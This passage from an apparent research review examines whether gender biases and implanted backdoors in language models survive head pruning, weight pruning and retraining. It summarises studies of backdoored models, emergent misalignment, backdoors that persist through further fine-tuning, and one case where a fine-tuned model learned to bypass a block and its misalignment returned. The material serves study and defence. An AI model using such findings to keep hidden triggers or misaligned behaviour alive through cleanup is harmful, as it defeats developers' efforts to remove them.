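Haseeb and Tahir also copied their five heads' outputs from each misaligned version into the original model and measured how far its residual stream moved towards the direction typical of misaligned answers. It moved 22 per cent of the way for medical advice, 48 per cent for finance and 52 per cent for extreme sports. The rest of the shift depended on other components.

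Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, make the same point about individual weights. They looked for weights that help a model answer harmful requests but matter little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing these weights, 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the total (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model), greatly reduced harmful answers. But when they zeroed everything else instead, the model stopped working. The weights were necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, because any answer also needs the parts of the model that produce language.

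To find out whether a bias needs the remaining heads, researchers have to remove those instead, starting with the ones that matter least to the bias or to general ability. A single pruned model that still has the bias shows that the bias doesn't need the removed heads. If the bias disappears, removing a different set of the same size might have left it intact.

### Removing half the heads

Zayed and colleagues ran a small version of this test as a baseline for their method. They removed up to a fifth of the heads, choosing those that contributed least to text prediction, and did not retrain the models. Gender bias did not fall consistently. They also suggest that about 30 per cent of the heads are crucial for language in most of their models, because protecting that share gave the best compromise between bias and perplexity. But they never removed the other 70 per cent together, so their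 results don't show that a model could work without them.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and removed 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the attention heads. In separate tests, they removed feed-forward layers instead. They expected the backdoors to depend on fewer parts than general ability does, and so to disappear sooner.

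The table shows the average results after pruning half the heads or half the feed-forward layers. Trait retention is calculated assuming an attack success rate (ASR) of zero without the backdoor, and capability retention is based on MMLU accuracy.

| Backdoor | Removed | ASR before | ASR after | Trait retention | Capability retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Heads | 21% | 10% | 48% | 55–61% |
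| Complying with harmful requests | Feed-forward layers | 21% | 7% | 33% | 55–61% |
| Strongly negative answers | Either | 46% | 26% | 57% | 58% |

The negative-answer backdoor weakened at about the same rate as general ability. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the other backdoor is more localised, because the models kept about 75 per cent of their MMLU score while the attack success rate halved. But that 75 per cent includes correct guesses. When only the score above chance is counted, the share of ability that remains after heads are removed is only about ten percentage points higher than the share of the backdoor that remains.

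These averages are rough. An ASR of 21 per cent before pruning suggests many of the backdoors barely worked, and some models complied with harmful requests even without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues also don't explain how they chose which heads to remove, and a better choice might have preserved more of the trait.

With 90 per cent removed, the attack success rate (ASR) for negative answers rose to between 61 and 81 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing. This doesn't show that the backdoor survived pruning better than the model's other abilities, because the judge only decided whether an answer was strongly negative, and the paper doesn't report how often the pruned models gave such answers without the trigger. The models could have become negative about everything, or produced broken text that the judge wrongly classed as negative.

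### BERT with a third of its heads

In 2022, Joniak and Aizawa used movement pruning, the trained masks described earlier, to search for a part of BERT with less gender bias. Much of that bias remained even after they removed 58 to 93 of the model's 144 heads.

The four versions in the table apply the training objective to either all layers or only the last, and to either single words or whole sentences. The stereotype score comes from StereoSet. A score of 50 per cent means no preference, so the distance from 50 measures the remaining bias. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks.

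| Version | Heads removed | Stereotype score | Bias remaining | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0 | 62.8% | 100% | 79.3 |
| All layers, words | 61 | 57.2% | 56% | 74.3 |
| All layers, sentences | 66 | 56.0% | 47% | 71.3 |
| Last layer, words | 58 | 58.5% | 66% | 74.0 |
| Last layer, sentences | 93 | 58.7% | 68% | 71.3 |

The last pruned version of BERT had 51 heads, about a third of the original total, and kept 68 per cent of its preference for stereotypes. A search that tried to preserve the bias could probably have kept more of it. However, the study used a single random seed, and the bias fell much further by another measure. The same model's score on one of the SEAT tests, which compare word vectors, fell from 1.04 to 0.09.

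Pruning mostly removed heads from the intermediate layers, but layer 5, counting from zero, kept the most heads in every version. Joniak and Aizawa then trained the model without pruning, applying the debiasing objective to layers 1 to 4. The sentence version lowered the stereotype score to 53.5 per cent, with a GLUE score of 74.7. They conclude that gender bias sits mostly in the intermediate layers. The experiment without pruning supports this better than the pruning results do, since pruning can also remove heads that have nothing to do with bias.

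The researchers also tried removing square blocks of weights, 32, 64 or 128 weights wide. This brought the stereotype score close to 50 per cent in several versions, but the GLUE score fell to between 62 and 68, and some models did no better than guessing on a test of grammar. The researchers dropped blocks of 256, 384 and 768 because training did not settle on a usable result. They call the choice of block size a main limitation of their work.

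Pruning square blocks removed at most eight whole heads. To check whether this was because the original weights were frozen, the researchers repeated the experiment with 32×32 blocks and let the weights change. GLUE scores rose by 6 to 12 points, but again no whole head was removed. The researchers suggest that the bias may be distributed over multiple heads. The result is weak evidence for this, because removing a head this way would mean pruning all 48 blocks in its share of a single matrix.

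### Compressed models that keep every head

Most studies of bias in compressed models remove individual weights instead of heads. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), for example, prunes nine models this way. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tests three chat models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. One of the methods it uses, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it receives and zeroes the weights with the smallest products.

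The pruning experiment used 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ, where the correct reply is "unknown" and the other two options name a group. Removing half the weights hardly changed the share of stereotyped answers in Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini. In Mistral-7B, the share rose from 28 to 52 per cent, although perplexity rose by only 3.5 per cent.

That increase may reflect fewer "unknown" answers rather than stronger stereotypes in Mistral. If the pruned model had stopped answering "unknown" altogether, 52 per cent would be almost an even split between the two groups. This nearly happened with 70 per cent of the weights removed. The last two columns below, calculated from the other figures, show how often the model chose the stereotyped group when it named one.

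| Model | "Unknown", intact | "Unknown", pruned | Stereotyped, intact | Stereotyped, pruned | Stereotyped when naming a group, intact | Stereotyped when naming a group, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% | 33.7% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 92% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 26.5% | 28.2% | 40.5% | 71% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8% | 27.0% | 14.9% | 38.1% | 74% | 52% |

All three models gave more stereotyped answers after pruning, but their preference for the stereotyped group almost disappeared. They had mainly lost the ability to recognise that a question had no answer.

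Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47 to 59 per cent of the questions that had never produced a stereotyped answer produced at least one after this pruning. They asked each question five times. A model choosing at random each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87 per cent of the questions, so their result isn't good evidence of new stereotypes.

The results at 50 per cent suggest that a bias can survive heavy compression, but they don't show how many heads the bias needs, because every head was still there with some of its weights missing.

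### Retraining after pruning

Developers often retrain a pruned model to recover lost ability. This makes the results of a bias experiment hard to interpret, because further training can weaken an implanted bias even without pruning.

In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers tested 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training the backdoored models to answer ordinary questions like a pirate, with no triggers in the training data. Backdoors implanted with LoRA were much easier to erase than those from full fine-tuning, although a higher LoRA rank narrowed the difference. Even in the more robust models, the unwanted behaviour became about 25 per cent less frequent before mathematical ability fell by 10 per cent.

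Recent learning is sometimes harder to erase. The researchers also trained a model on the answers to a general-knowledge test, and it remembered most of them after pirate training. They caution that complex behaviours may be easier to erase than memorised answers.

The effect of further training on a trait depends on how the trait was introduced and on the new training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that two ordinary backdoors almost vanished after training on programming and mathematics problems, with less than 30 per cent persisting in any model. Others survived almost completely, including one made with BadEdit, which writes a backdoor into feed-forward modules. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a backdoor in a sentiment task had an attack success rate of 67 per cent after training on other tasks, and 100 per cent when that training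 included clean sentiment examples.

An experiment that retrains its pruned model therefore also needs to retrain an unpruned one in the same way. In this invented example, the figures are trait retention:

| | No retraining | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 35% |
| Half the heads removed | 80% | 30% |

Retraining alone lowers retention of the trait to 35 per cent, pruning alone to 80 per cent, and the two together to 30 per cent. Someone who measured only the pruned and retrained model might wrongly blame pruning for the whole loss.

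Chapagain and colleagues compared retrained models in their tests on BERT. One of their methods removed 20 per cent of the heads in the early layers, rising to 80 per cent in the deepest. If the rate rose evenly, the method removed about half of all heads. The table shows the share of negative reviews that each model still classified as positive when the trigger was present.

| Model | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
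|---|---|---|
| Retrained with all heads | 41.7 ± 4.0% | 35.4 ± 2.1% |
| Pruned by layer, then retrained | 37.4 ± 0.8% | 33.0 ± 2.4% |

Removing roughly half the heads made a difference of only two to four points. The part of these backdoors that survived retraining therefore depended little on the removed heads, at least in this small model. Retraining may have helped the remaining heads take over the removed heads' function, but the study doesn't report the pruned model's results before retraining.

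Retraining can also bring a trait back. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked certain internal features during fine-tuning to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned. This worked for one pass through the data, but with longer training the model learned to bypass the block and the misalignment returned. If the retraining data contains the bias, a pruned model might relearn it using other heads.

### Learning a bias with fewer heads

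A trained model may depend on certain heads for a bias that it could have learned without them. Researchers can test this by removing heads before the fine-tuning that implants the bias, then checking whether the smaller model learns it equally well.

Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test on individual weights. Before fine-tuning, they removed weights that contribute to emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training topic. The pruned models still learned the harmful behaviour on that topic, but it spread less to other topics. Repeating the test with whole heads would show more directly how many heads a trait needs.

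Small models also show that some biases require very few heads. The toy models in the feed-forward experiments had only 12 heads each and still learned a backdoor that turned positive text negative. DistilGPT-2 has 72 heads and measurable gender bias. A larger model may learn a more complex version of a bias, or spread it over more heads because they are available, so these examples don't show how many heads a bias uses in a model such as Qwen2.5-7B.

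### How much smaller the model becomes

Even if a bias survives without many of the heads, removing them saves little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and each query head works with vectors of 128 numbers. Deleting a query head removes its part of the query matrix and its part of the output matrix, which have the same size:

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 128 = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ weights}$$

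Each key-value head also has 1,048,576 weights. These weights, and the memory that stores the head's keys and values while the model generates text, have to stay until all four query heads that share the key-value head are gone.

| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Weights deleted | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One query head | 1.05 million | 0.01% |
| One whole group of four query heads | 5.2 million | 0.07% |
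| 31 query heads, with no complete group | 32.5 million | 0.4% |
| Every head | 1.34 billion | 17% |

Thirty-one heads are about 3 per cent of the total, the same share that researchers removed in the Llama-2 backdoor experiments. If these heads included seven complete groups, the reduction in the model's weights would rise to only 0.5 per cent. Deleting half of all the heads, in whole groups, would remove only about 8 per cent of the weights, because most of them are in the feed-forward layers.

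Masking a head saves no storage, because its weights are still in the file. Rath and Maliakkal found the same when they set individual weights to zero. On an Apple computer, their pruned models took up as much space as the originals and ran no faster.
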